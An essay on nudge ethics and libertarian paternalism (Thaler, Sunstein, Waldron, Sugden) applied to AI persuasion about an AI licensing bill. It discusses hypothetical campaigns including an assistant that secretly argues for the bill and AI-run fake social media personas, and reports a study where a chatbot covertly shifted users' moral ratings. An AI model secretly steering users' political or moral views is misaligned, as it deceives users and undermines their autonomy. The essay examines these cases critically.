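# Nudge ethics and libertarian paternalism as a guide to AI persuasion about AI policy

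## Nudges, libertarian paternalism and the question about AI persuasion

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or greatly changing the incentives. Putting the fruit before the desserts in a cafeteria line is a nudge. So is enrolling new employees in a pension plan and letting them opt out with a form. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments quickly took up the idea. When the revised edition came out (Thaler and Sunstein, 2021), the publisher counted more than 400 "nudge units", teams that apply the method inside governments.

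Philosophers and economists have argued since 2003 over whether this kind of steering respects autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her choices by her own reasoning and values. The debate produced some working principles about which nudges are acceptable. AI systems now discuss politics with their users and can take a side. Could principles developed for cafeterias and pension forms permit or forbid an AI system to change many people's views about how governments should regulate AI?

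### Libertarian paternalism

Thaler and Sunstein (2003) set out the view behind nudging before the book, in *Libertarian Paternalism*, which they wrote for fellow economists, many of whom used "paternalistic" as an insult. They described the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She has to put the food in some order. She could choose the order that she thinks would leave customers best off, choose at random, or maliciously try to make everyone as obese as possible. In a longer article for lawyers, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) added a fourth option, which was to give customers what they would choose on their own. They doubted that she could always do this, because if the order affects what customers take, then within some range they have no settled preference for her to follow. They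 recommended the order she thinks would leave customers best off, and saw no reason for libertarians to object, since customers who want cake can still have it.

A policy is paternalistic, in their usage, if whoever adopts it wants to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off. It is libertarian if people remain free to opt out. Libertarian paternalism is the view that private and public institutions may adopt policies that are both. In its most cautious forms, people can depart from the planner's preferred option with almost no effort, as with a phone setting that the owner can change with one click.

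Thaler and Sunstein changed what they meant by "better off". In their 2003 paper for economists, they wanted to measure it "as objectively as possible", looking for choices that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. In their 2008 book, they wrote that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", a phrase Sunstein (2016) repeated when replying to critics in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*. Most people now associate the view with this later standard, which constrains the planner much more because she may no longer rely on her own idea of a good life.

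The standard example is pension enrolment. New employees had to fill in a form to join most American 401(k) plans, a type of workplace savings plan. Under automatic enrolment, an employee receives the same information but is in the plan unless she opts out. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrolment rose from 49 percent to 86 percent under the new rule. Part of this increase reflects people joining earlier, because most employees eventually join anyway when the employer adds its own contributions. Thaler and Sunstein pointed out that very few automatically enrolled employees left once they noticed they had been enrolled, and took this as a sign that the plan suited them.

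Employees' staying in the plan isn't strong evidence that they approve of it, and a footnote by Sunstein and Thaler helps to show why. The company in Madrian and Shea's study also had to pick a default savings rate, and it picked 3 percent of pay. A majority of employees stayed at that rate, although fewer than 1 percent of those hired before the change had chosen it. Inertia explains both their staying at that rate and their staying in the plan.

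Governments set defaults too. New Jersey's default car insurance policy was cheaper but didn't include a full right to sue, which drivers could add for a higher premium. Pennsylvania's default included the full right at a higher premium, and drivers could give it up to pay less. About 20 percent of New Jersey drivers ended up with the full right to sue, compared with 75 percent in Pennsylvania. Sunstein and Thaler saw no reason to think that drivers in the two states wanted such different things.

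### What counts as a nudge

Most later writers start from the 2008 book's definition of a nudge, which Joly Chock (2020) quotes in *The Ethics and Applications of Nudges*. A nudge is "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in a ...", provided that it forbids no options and does not significantly change people's economic incentives. Choice architecture is the setting in which people choose, including the order of a menu, the default on a form, the size of the type on a website and the wording of the options. For example, patients agree to a risky operation far more often when they hear that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than when they hear that 10 percent are dead, although both sentences report the same fact.

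Whoever designs the setting is the choice architect, whether a doctor, a waiter or a civil servant. Joly Chock stresses that choice architects need not intend to influence anyone, a point many critics of nudging overlook. Intention is not part of the definition of a nudge, so a restaurant's layout nudges customers even if the owner never thought about it. A nudge also need not benefit the person being nudged. Amazon's one-click ordering is a nudge, and it helps Amazon sell things. Nudging is a method, and libertarian paternalism is a view about when institutions may use it on purpose and for whose benefit.

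In an interview published in *How does 'nudging' work as an intervention technique?* (Fusaro, Sunstein and colleagues, 2021), Sunstein excluded taxes, subsidies, mandates and bans from the definition of a nudge. A beach sign warning of dangerous currents counts as one, because swimmers can read it and still swim. He thought that the basic theory had changed little since 2008, but he saw more nudging for the sake of third parties. For example, automatic enrolment in clean-energy tariffs in Switzerland is meant to cut emissions, and the customer's own welfare is secondary. Sunstein and Thaler had already called this "libertarian benevolence" in 2003 and treated it as a companion to their main proposal. Nudging for third parties is relevant to legislation because a law on AI would affect far more people than the voter a campaign is trying to persuade.

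### Educative and architectural nudges

Many disputes about nudging go wrong because the two sides have different nudges in mind. In *Nudging and Its Discontents*, Sunstein (2026) separates educative nudges, such as labels, warnings and reminders, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment. One of his favourite cases is free school lunches in the United States, where many poor families had a legal right to the meals but never signed up. The government let schools enrol eligible children without an application, and in the 2021 interview he put the number of children getting meals this way at 15 million.

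An educative nudge gives a person something to consider. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein suggests that it may correct unrealistic optimism, or the tendency to give the present too much weight relative to the future. An architectural nudge can work on someone who learns nothing. The parent whose child now gets lunch may never find out that the rule changed. Sunstein counts this as a benefit for people who would rather not deal with the matter, but it also makes critics of architectural nudges uneasy.

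Educative nudges raise a problem of their own, because somebody selects the information. In his 2016 reply, Sunstein discusses the philosopher Chris Mills, who warns that a selective framing of the facts can threaten the recipient's autonomy. A warning label covers only a product's risks, which is usually harmless because the seller advertises its benefits. It is less clear that one-sided information about a disputed law is harmless.

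Neither Thaler nor Sunstein ever held that a nudge is acceptable merely because it leaves every option open. In the interview by Fusaro and colleagues, Sunstein summarised what the 2021 edition calls a bill of rights for nudging:

- Nudges should be transparent, with nothing covert about them.
- They should serve the interests of the people they steer, and fit those people's values.
- The public should be able to reject a nudge that it dislikes.
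- Nudges should respect the constitution of the country in question.

### From nudges to AI persuasion

These rules developed around mild steering that people could usually see if they looked. AI persuasion is an AI system's attempt to change what people believe, support or do through messages or conversation, and it need not be mild or visible. In the 2026 essay, Sunstein expects AI to help governments become much better at nudging, "frequently for better" and sometimes for worse. Persuasion about AI policy is unusual because the AI system, or the company behind it, may have a stake in the law under discussion.

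The question of AI persuasion also matters to some people who worry about catastrophe from AI. *We should think about the pivotal act again* was written by a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about the danger. It proposes that the first very powerful AI, if it is aligned with human interests, should tell society about the risk, build voluntary support for strict regulation and then switch itself off. But *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that a language model arguing on social media would not stop a rival laboratory from building a dangerous system.

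An obvious objection is that arguing with people is a different activity from nudging them. It helps to keep four kinds of influence apart.

- To nudge is to change the setting of a choice so that people predictably choose differently, with every option still open.
- To persuade is to offer someone reasons or appeals in the hope that she will change her mind.
- To deceive is to try to make someone believe what one takes to be false.
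- To coerce is to remove an option, or to threaten people with a penalty for taking it.

(Manipulation is harder to place, and philosophers dispute its definition.)

The objection is correct on these definitions. An argument for a bill meets the two negative conditions in the 2008 definition, because it doesn't forbid any options or significantly change economic incentives. But it is a reason for choosing one way, which the listener can weigh and may find bad, rather than an aspect of the choice architecture.

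Still, the border between nudges and arguments is blurry. Sunstein's shorter definitions, on which a nudge is any intervention that steers people without material incentives and lets them go their own way, would cover nearly every argument. Researchers also count some appeals as nudges. A survey of 952 Swedes and Americans by Hagman, Andersson, Västfjäll and Tinghög, which Sunstein describes in his reply to critics, included a message from the state telling taxpayers that paying their taxes is the right thing to do. More than 80 percent of respondents in each country found it acceptable. A chatbot that spends half an hour answering a voter's objections is doing something related, but it would be odd to let approval of a one-sentence moral appeal settle whether the chatbot's persuasion is ethical.

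Nudge ethics can guide AI persuasion only by analogy, except where an AI product contains nudges in the strict sense, such as the order in which a chatbot lists options or a pre-ticked box that sends a letter to the user's representative. The analogy needs to be checked separately for each principle. The freedom to opt out, for example, applies differently to persuasion, because an employee who dislikes a pension plan can leave it by sending in a form, while a voter has no similar procedure for dropping a belief formed in conversation.

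### The licensing campaign

Sunstein complains that abstraction is a trap in this field, and that an ethical point about default rules may be false of warnings. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI persuasion, since the term covers both a labelled campaign chatbot and a swarm of fake accounts. Using a fixed example helps to avoid this.

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require developers to get a licence before training the most powerful AI models. An advocacy group supports the bill and pays for an AI campaign to win over voters. The campaign could take any of four forms.

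1. Version 1 is a chatbot that voters choose to open. It names its sponsor and tells them that its aim is to win their support for the bill.
2. Version 2 is a chatbot that makes the same arguments but hides its aim. A voter who opens it may well think that she is getting a neutral explanation.
3. Version 3 is a general-purpose assistant, the sort that people use for recipes and tax forms. Whenever AI regulation comes up, it secretly argues for the bill.
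4. Version 4 is a network of fake people on social media. An AI system runs all of them and adapts each one to the particular person it is meant to win over.

Because the first two versions make the same arguments, any moral difference between them has to come from the concealment. In Version 3 the user also doesn't get to decide whether to hear a case about the bill, since she opened the assistant for something else. She knows she is talking to a machine, but the targets of Version 4 don't, and two neighbours may hear quite different cases from two fictitious people. None of the four versions coerces anyone, and every voter remains free to oppose the bill, so freedom of choice alone is unlikely to distinguish the versions.

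Supporters of the bill will be tempted to judge the campaign kindly, and opponents harshly. The mirror test guards against both biases by requiring that any verdict on a version also hold for the same version of a campaign against the bill. Suppose a trade association sincerely believes that licences would hand the industry to a few large companies. If Version 3 is acceptable because its sponsors are sure they are protecting the public, then the association may also build an assistant that secretly argues against the bill, because its members are just as sure.

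The test requires less than neutrality. Sunstein wants choice architects at least to aspire to neutrality "across political views", which makes sense for a government designing a ballot paper, but an advocacy group has no such duty. Version 1 is openly one-sided and could still pass. The test also doesn't imply that the two sides have equally good arguments. A supporter of the bill may reply that if unlicensed AI really could kill a great many people, the two campaigns differ in the one respect that counts. That may be true, but voters and regulators need a rule about methods while the dispute is still going on, when each side will say that it is the exception.

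## The argument that steering is unavoidable and leaves people free

Sunstein and Thaler's first defence of nudging is that somebody has to arrange the choice, and any arrangement will push people one way or another. The argument runs in four steps:

1. People always meet a choice in some order, in some wording and with some result if they do nothing.
2. No presentation is neutral, because each one leads some people to choose differently.
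3. Whoever presents the choice therefore can't avoid influencing it.
4. So she may pick the presentation that she thinks will help people, as long as they can opt out cheaply.

If this argument holds for a cafeteria, it might also hold for an AI system, which has to phrase its answers in some way.

### Is any presentation neutral?

Nobody seriously denies that a choice has to be presented in some form. Sunstein and Thaler further claim that no form is neutral, and the best evidence in their law article comes from researchers who were trying not to influence anyone. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes wanted to know how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying on the road. They asked each person about one sum of money, then raised or lowered it until they had found the least and the most that person might pay. The first sum was £25 for some people and £75 for others, chosen at random.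 For one reduction in risk, the group that started at £25 would pay at most £149, while the group that started at £75 would pay at least £232.

Effects this large depend on people not knowing what they want. Sunstein and Thaler admit that most adults know which ice cream they like, and that a shop whose default flavour was asparagus would only annoy them. Most voters have probably thought less about licences for AI developers, so the wording of an answer about the licensing bill could matter a good deal.

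One apparent way to avoid steering people is to make them choose, as when an employer requires every new employee to tick yes or no. Thaler and Sunstein reply that this is one more arrangement with its own effects, and that many employees would rather not have to choose. Both points are true, but they don't show that all arrangements are equally partial. In *For Your Own Good*, the philosopher Lichtenberg (2016) describes an online experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. When participants had to answer yes or no, 79 percent agreed to donate. When they counted as donors unless they opted out, 82 percent stayed donors, and when they had to opt in, only 42 percent became donors. Compared with the forced choice, the opt-in rule distorted people's choices far more than the opt-out rule. A choice architect can't be neutral in the sense of having no effect, but can come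 close to being neutral in the sense of favouring no side.

Lichtenberg herself doubts that anyone can give even plain information neutrally. She retells a story by the legal scholar William Simon, who as a young lawyer defended a housekeeper, Mrs. Jones, accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Simon explained the advantages of a plea deal, then the disadvantages, and finally remarked that the deal wouldn't be "total justice". She was ready to refuse it. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations, but he put the disadvantages of a trial last, spent a little longer on the remote chance of jail and left out the remark about justice. She took the deal. We can't tell from the story how much the order mattered, since the colleague had also "stared in disbelief" when he heard her first decision. But anyone who gives advice faces the same choices about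 order and emphasis, and an AI assistant faces them many times a day.

### Effects and intentions

The argument's fourth step does not follow from its third. Thaler and Sunstein define paternalism by its purpose, but they show only that "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices" is unavoidable. A cafeteria director who arranges the food at random affects what her customers eat without steering them toward anything. For this reason, Schubert (2015), in *On the ethics of public nudging*, insists on separating mere choice architecture from purposeful nudging. He also warns critics not to idealize the status quo, because people's preferences already depended on their surroundings before governments began nudging.

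In their 2010 essay *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that the purpose behind an influence matters. They grant that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid doing so, and that a customer's choice may be no less her own if an accidental layout would have swayed her just as strongly. But they hold that even then, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another".

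A defender of nudging can reply that an architect who foresees an effect is responsible for it either way. Once the director knows that people eat more of whatever comes first, she can't put the cake there and say that she merely left things alone. Lichtenberg argues similarly that someone has to design forms and cafeterias, and that forbidding deliberate nudges lets nature take its "bossy and often undesirable course". She also finds "imposes the will" a loaded description of an influence that people can escape, and adds that even if such influence is bad in itself, the good it does may outweigh the bad.

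The reply succeeds on responsibility, since indifference doesn't excuse an effect that one could easily have changed. But intention still matters, because it governs what the architect does next. If customers walk past the fruit at the front to get to the cake, a director who only foresaw that fruit would sell better there will leave things alone, while one who is determined that they eat fruit will move the cake, and then move it again. Her customers now have somebody working against their inclinations, which they wouldn't have with an accidental layout. An AI system that aims to win support for a bill resembles the second director, and it can try a new wording with every reply.

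### What the right to opt out protects

Thaler and Sunstein also endorse nudges where influence is avoidable. They would let the cafeteria director move the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. They praise Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to use it, employees who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 11.6 percent in a little over two years. No employer has to offer such a scheme, so inevitability can't justify it, and the defence rests entirely on people's freedom to stay out or leave.

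This freedom is supposed to respect choosers and to protect them from bad planners, since they can reject a foolish or self-serving plan. Sunstein and Thaler thought that the libertarian part of their view also gave autonomy the weight it deserves.

Hausman and Welch disagree. Freedom in the narrow sense concerns which options a person can take. Autonomy, as they use the word, is the extent to which she controls her own evaluations and deliberation, and someone can reduce it while leaving every option open. They suppose that subliminal messages work and imagine a government that makes broadcasters flash "Brush your teeth!" during popular programmes. Nobody is forced to brush, but they think this may threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than a fine for driving without a seat belt. A driver who buckles up to avoid the fine still makes up her own mind, though she has fewer options. In another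 passage, which Gingerich (2015) quotes, they call attempts to undermine a person's control over her deliberation "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion".

Pension defaults are very different from subliminal messages, and Hausman and Welch don't condemn all nudges. They see little threat in cooling-off periods, which make people wait before a decision becomes final, because these counteract hasty judgment without favouring any option. They also ask whether a nudge distorts a decision more than the circumstances would have anyway. This test is more useful than asking whether people still have the option to refuse, since even the victim of the subliminal message has that option.

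Riccardo Rebonato, who criticizes libertarian paternalism on libertarian grounds, doubts that people can really opt out of nudges. *A Critical Assessment of Libertarian Paternalism* (Rebonato 2014) distinguishes the effective ability to reverse a nudge from the nominal ability. An employee who can leave a pension plan by sending in a form has the nominal ability, but nudges often work because people tend not to send in forms. If inertia and framing are as powerful as Thaler and Sunstein maintain, many people who would like to leave will stay. Rebonato also asks whether the softer kind of paternalism is preferable to the traditional kind, which is more coercive but easier to see.

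In his November 2026 essay, Sunstein calls Rebonato's book the best set of criticisms of nudging. He finds some other critics less helpful. Some of them say that nudges distract governments from stronger measures, and Sunstein answers that there is no reliable evidence of this and that nobody thinks governments should only nudge. Others say that nudges do nothing, and he answers that some fail, while others have big or even "huge" effects.

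That answer makes Rebonato's question harder to dismiss, because a default that moves nearly everyone may be one that few people can effectively refuse. It may also be one that nearly everyone likes. Parents presumably already wanted the free school lunches, whereas most employees seem to have ended up with the 3 percent savings rate without actively choosing it. We can't distinguish these cases by the size of the effect. The philosopher Yashar Saghai's account of resistibility offers a better criterion, which is how easily a person can notice an influence and decline to follow it.

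### Waldron on dignity

An influence that is easy to refuse may still be insulting, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in his 2014 review of Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* for The New York Review of Books. He is concerned with dignity, by which he means self-respect, a person's sense of her own worth as a chooser. Automatic enrolment uses people's laziness to their advantage without teaching them to think about retirement. "My choosing is being made a mere means to my ends by somebody else," he writes. The attitude reminds him of what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "Government House utilitarianism", in which a ruling elite knows the moral truth and hands simpler rules to the natives.

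Waldron extends the complaint to true statistics. Americans reported about 112 million episodes of drunk driving a year, and in 2010 drunk-driving crashes killed 10,228 people, or roughly one for every 11,000 episodes. Officials prefer to tell the public that alcohol is responsible for 31 percent of traffic deaths. Both figures are accurate, but only the first helps a driver to judge how risky one trip is, and officials choose the second because it frightens people into behaving well. (A voter who is deciding whether the country needs stricter drink-driving laws has more use for the second.)

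Waldron says that Sunstein answers the worry about dignity in *Why Nudge?* by treating dignity as part of autonomy, and then autonomy as a rough stand-in for welfare. Waldron calls this tone-deaf, with some justice, since people can resent being managed even when it does them good. Sunstein has better answers elsewhere. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013), he points out that other people already make most of the decisions that affect us, such as where to put stop signs and how to test food for disease, and that we would be overwhelmed if they didn't. In *The Ethics of Nudging*, he argues that some nudges serve autonomy by freeing people's limited attention for what they care about most, and that nudges need not compromise dignity. He also asks what is demeaning about automatic enrolment that anyone may leave.

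Waldron largely concedes the last point. He finds Sunstein's nudges sensible individually but worries about "nudge-world", where somebody has arranged almost every choice he makes. Sunstein's reply is persuasive about stop signs because people are glad to leave those to others. Political opinions are different, because a voter whose assistant has quietly settled her opinion never chose to leave it to anyone. Many voters do follow a party's lead, but they picked the party and know they are following it.

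### The assistant and the campaign

Suppose a voter asks an ordinary AI assistant with no hidden instructions whether the licensing bill is a good idea. The assistant has to begin with one side's case. It must call the licence a safety check, a permit or something else, and it must leave out most of the arguments. Refusing to answer would also influence the voter, since she will rely on whatever she reads next. The inevitability argument holds here, and nobody can fairly blame the developer merely because the answer influences her.

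The argument doesn't entitle the developer to choose the influence it likes best. Almost everyone agrees that fruit is healthier than cake, so the cafeteria director has some idea of what would help her customers. But the voter is asking whether the bill deserves support, and the developer can't assume an answer when deciding how the assistant should word its reply. Random order is a poor idea for a cafeteria's food but quite a good one for the arguments about a disputed bill. If half of all users see the supporters' case first and half see the opponents', the order favours neither side overall, although it may still sway individuals. The developer can't choose the wording at random, but it can look for terms that both sides accept. It can also have the assistant explain what a statistic measures, so that a true figure doesn't mislead.

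The inevitability argument covers none of the four versions of the advocacy group's campaign, because the group doesn't have to launch any of them. That includes version 3, the general-purpose assistant that secretly argues for the bill. The assistant has to word its answers somehow, but the group chose to have it look for the wording that wins support.

Lichtenberg observes that if governments refuse to nudge, people still won't choose free of influence, because soft drink and snack companies will go on putting their products at the front of the vending machine. The group could fall back on a similar argument, that the bill's opponents will be trying to influence voters anyway. This is a reason to answer the opponents, but it doesn't justify every method of answering them. It also fails the mirror test as a justification for secrecy, because the trade association could cite the group's hidden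 assistant as grounds for building its own.

If the campaign can't be defended as unavoidable, the group has to rely on the voter's freedom to opt out. But she can't opt out of an argument she has already read. She can still oppose the bill, but doing so doesn't undo the argument's influence, and she may remember a striking figure long after she has forgotten who supplied it. She can easily avoid the influence beforehand by declining to listen. Version 1, the chatbot that announces its sponsor and its aim, gives her this chance. A user of Version 2 can close the window but doesn't know that there is a campaign to avoid. The user of Version 3 would have to give up her assistant, or at least stop asking it about AI regulation, and she has no reason to consider either. The targets of Version 4 would have to suspect that people they talk to online aren't real.

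Once a voter has read the argument, the closest she can come to opting out is to check it. That may be enough, since nobody needs to escape a good reason she has examined and accepted. But a voter checks more carefully when she knows that someone is trying to persuade her, and in the three concealed versions she doesn't know this.

An assistant can make its answers easy to check, for instance by offering the strongest case against what it has just said. If it does, Sunstein and Thaler's defence permits it to answer questions about the bill, even though the order and wording of any answer will unavoidably have some effect. The defence doesn't permit a developer to tilt those answers toward the bill, or a group to start a campaign. Version 1 may well still be acceptable, but it would have to be justified on the grounds that it openly gives voters reasons, which is how Hausman and Welch think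 a government should influence its citizens.

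## "Better off, as judged by themselves" when the subject is a law

Libertarian paternalism requires that people be free to opt out of a nudge and that the nudge make them better off by their own judgment. The second requirement distinguishes default pension enrolment from a rack of sweets beside the till. People can decline either one, but most employees want to have money when they are old, whereas few shoppers came in hoping to buy sweets.

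*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares good nudges to a GPS device. The driver picks the destination and the device suggests a route, which she may ignore. This is paternalistic about means, because it assumes that she may not know the best way, but it takes her destination as given. Whether the comparison fits the licensing campaign depends largely on whether a voter's opinion of the bill is more like a route, chosen to serve her goals, or a destination, which is a goal itself.

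### Before the nudge or after it

Sunstein lists difficulties with the phrase "as judged by themselves." People may judge an outcome differently before and after a nudge. They may also judge badly because they lack information or are biased, so a planner might ask what they would think if they were informed and unbiased. Sunstein works through the problem using hypothetical people.

Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines, but he forgets, so he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. Meredith wants to lose weight and uses calorie labels to see which dishes to avoid. Both want the same thing before and after the nudge, so it doesn't matter when we ask them whether it makes them better off.

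Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and can't quit. Then the government puts graphic pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets, and he stops. Before he quits, Ted wants cigarettes but also wants to stop wanting them. Philosophers call the second desire a second-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences. Sunstein sides with Ted's second-order preference because Ted does too, both before and after he quits.

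Thomas's case is harder. He is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have a risky operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing what he could lose without it, and Thomas agrees. If the doctor had instead stressed what he could lose by having it, Thomas would have declined. He would be content with either choice. Sunstein concedes that the standard doesn't tell the doctor which advice to give. It rules out advice that Thomas would regret, but to choose between the remaining options, the doctor has to consider directly what would be good for Thomas or find out what well-informed patients choose.

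Sunstein later took this concession further with the philosopher L. A. Paul. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that the standard gives no single answer for life-changing experiences in general, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden had argued that Thaler and Sunstein use "as judged by themselves" in two senses, and that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. In his rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he accepts Sunstein's verdicts on Luke and Ted but doubts that many people are like Ted. Sunstein had asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, "whether large or small", and 70 percent said yes. Sugden answers that this sets a very low bar, and that the question opened with "Many people believe", which is itself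 a nudge. He would rather count the people who use devices to restrain themselves. When one British betting firm gave its 2.7 million online users a "panic button" to lock their own accounts, they locked about 3,000 a week. That is one user in 900 each week, which is hard to call common or rare without knowing how many of the others wish they could stop.

Some evidence suggests that people welcome help with goals they already have. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people about techniques for changing their own diet, exercise, drinking, smoking and finances. People accepted a technique more readily if they expected it to work, and their desire to change partly explained this link. This supports Sunstein for people who want to change but provides little evidence about those who don't.

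Sunstein treats the doctor's advice as changing Thomas's preference, after which we can ask him whether he is glad. Sugden's deeper objection is that the advice only puts Thomas in a different context. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that frames the facts the other way, and wish he had refused. His judgment about what is good for him depends on the frame, so we can't use it to decide which frame he should choose in.

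One possible solution is to ask what Thomas would want if he were fully informed and made no mistakes, which economists call his latent preference. Sugden denies that we have grounds to think people have such preferences. His best example, which Collins retells in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, is a café customer called SuperReasoner, who is brilliant, forgets nothing and never gives in to temptation. He likes cake and fruit equally, and feels a desire for whichever is at the front of the display, even though he makes no error that anyone could correct. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* makes a similar criticism of Thaler and Sunstein's standard, on the grounds that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and proposes a different test of when people choose badly.

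The objection only weakens the case for pension defaults to a limited extent, since nearly everyone prefers some income in old age to none. It is a stronger objection when people have hardly thought about the question, as is the case for most voters on AI licences.

### Why a bill differs from a cigarette

Some political influence does fit the standard, because it helps people pursue aims they already have. A voter who supports the licensing bill but keeps forgetting to write to her representative is in Luke's position, and a reminder helps her. A voter who opposes the bill because she thinks it would require a licence for using a chatbot at home is in Meredith's. Telling her that it covers only the training of the most powerful models helps her judge whether the bill conflicts with what she already wants.

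Ted has no obvious counterpart here, because hardly anyone opposes a bill while wishing she could stop. Many voters resemble Thomas, because they would be content with whichever opinion a skilled persuader gave them first. The advocacy group and the trade association on the other side could therefore both report that the people they persuaded are happy with their new view. If that were enough, both campaigns would pass the test, even though they lead to opposite laws.

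For other voters, an opinion of the bill is at least partly an end in itself. Someone may oppose licences because she believes people should be able to build things without asking the government's permission. That belief is one of the values by which she judges whether her life and her country are going well. The smoker's nudge helped him act on his values, but a campaign that wins this voter over has to change hers or persuade her that something else matters more.

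Persuasion of this kind can be entirely proper, and people do it to each other all the time. But the persuader can't justify it by saying it helps the voter achieve goals they already have.

### Nudges for other people's sake

The phrase "better off" is also a problem because some nudges, like the Swiss clean-energy defaults, are meant to benefit people other than those they steer. Researchers call these pro-social nudges and distinguish them from pro-self nudges, which are meant to benefit the person they steer. In the survey of Swedes and Americans that included the moral appeal to taxpayers, respondents generally accepted both kinds, but accepted pro-social nudges significantly less often.

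*As Judged by Themselves* (Sunstein, 2016) applies the standard to cases in which only the chooser's own welfare is at stake. A law on AI also affects other people. If the bill prevents a disaster, it protects people who never voted on it, including foreigners and children. Some voters may also lose their jobs because of it. An engineer at an AI company could vote for the bill knowing that she will be worse off, and nobody would say she had misjudged her own good.

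The licensing bill also removes an option. An employee enrolled in a pension plan by default can leave, and her enrolment doesn't bind her colleagues. But if an AI campaign persuades enough voters, the bill passes and binds everyone, including those who heard the campaign and rejected it. The approval of the people the campaign persuaded isn't evidence that the others are better off by their own judgment.

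We could judge an influence by people's values instead of their welfare, and ask whether it fits what they care about, for themselves or for others. Sunstein's survey research suggests that the public already judges nudges this way. *Which Nudges Do People Like* (2019) found that majorities of Americans supported 22 realistic nudges and disapproved of 12 hypothetical ones, with broad agreement across party lines. They disliked nudges that went against most choosers' interests or values, and nudges whose aims they considered illicit. This broader standard can cover a law that protects strangers, but it helps less when a bill divides the public, since most people may not share any values about licences.

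### Illicit ends

Sunstein's rule against illicit ends is easier to apply to politics because it concerns the choice architect's aims. The Mandarin's *Cass Sunstein's Bill of Rights for Nudging* reports his version for officials, which excludes religious and political favouritism and any attempt by a government at "self-entrenchment". Copenhagen Business School's *Researchers*, a news item about a proposed bill of rights for nudging, gives the example of a voting card that prints some candidates' names in large bold letters and others in small, illegible ones. The card forbids no option, and the candidates in bold may even be the better ones, but it is still illegitimate because the election exists to let voters decide which candidates are better.

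The same holds if the ballot on the licensing bill prints "yes" in bold. Supporters may be right that the bill would save lives, but this wouldn't entitle an official to design the ballot to favor "yes". An official also wouldn't be entitled to use a public chatbot's answers about AI to help the governing party in the next election.

The advocacy group isn't a government, and wanting a law to pass is a legitimate aim. The rule becomes relevant if the sponsor stands to gain. Suppose a large AI company pays for the campaign, expecting that it could easily get a licence and that its smaller rivals couldn't. Its aim would then resemble self-entrenchment. Under the mirror test, the same suspicion applies to members of the trade association, who save money if no licence is required. Sponsors often have mixed motives. A company may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also welcome having fewer competitors.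 So the rule will catch blatant cases and miss many others. It also can't distinguish the four versions of the campaign, since a group with an honest aim could run any of them.

### When persuasion changes the judge

Sunstein illustrates a further difficulty with the example of Jonathan, who likes to talk on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings make him stop, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He didn't want the warnings beforehand, but he is grateful for them afterwards. Most of us trust Jonathan's later judgment because we agree with him about driving. Sunstein quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, and admits that it "may not be entirely comforting" if a nudge passes the test because it altered people's preferences. He still thinks later approval is highly relevant to how satisfied people are.

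Political persuasion makes the "as judged by themselves" test circular. A campaign changes what a voter values, and she then approves of the campaign because she judges it by her new values. The more thoroughly it changed her values, the surer she is to approve, so her approval can't show that the change was good. Judging by her earlier values doesn't work either, because that standard would make it wrong to persuade anyone to care about something new, or to talk a friend out of a prejudice.

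*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot can alter the standards by which people judge. The 53 participants were recruited at the University of Hong Kong, and their average age was about 23. Each read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to shift the rating without revealing that aim. It argued for leniency if the participant had given more than 5, and for strictness if less than 5. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated the scene again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenes once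 more about two weeks later.

Average ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed:

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Made small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but they found no significant difference between the second and third ratings, so it is safer to say that the effect lasted. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway, so drift could explain the apparent effect. The small-talk rounds don't rule this out by themselves, because high and low ratings that drifted would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that excluded this explanation.

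They also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, since participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because a person can notice that someone is arguing with her and still like him.

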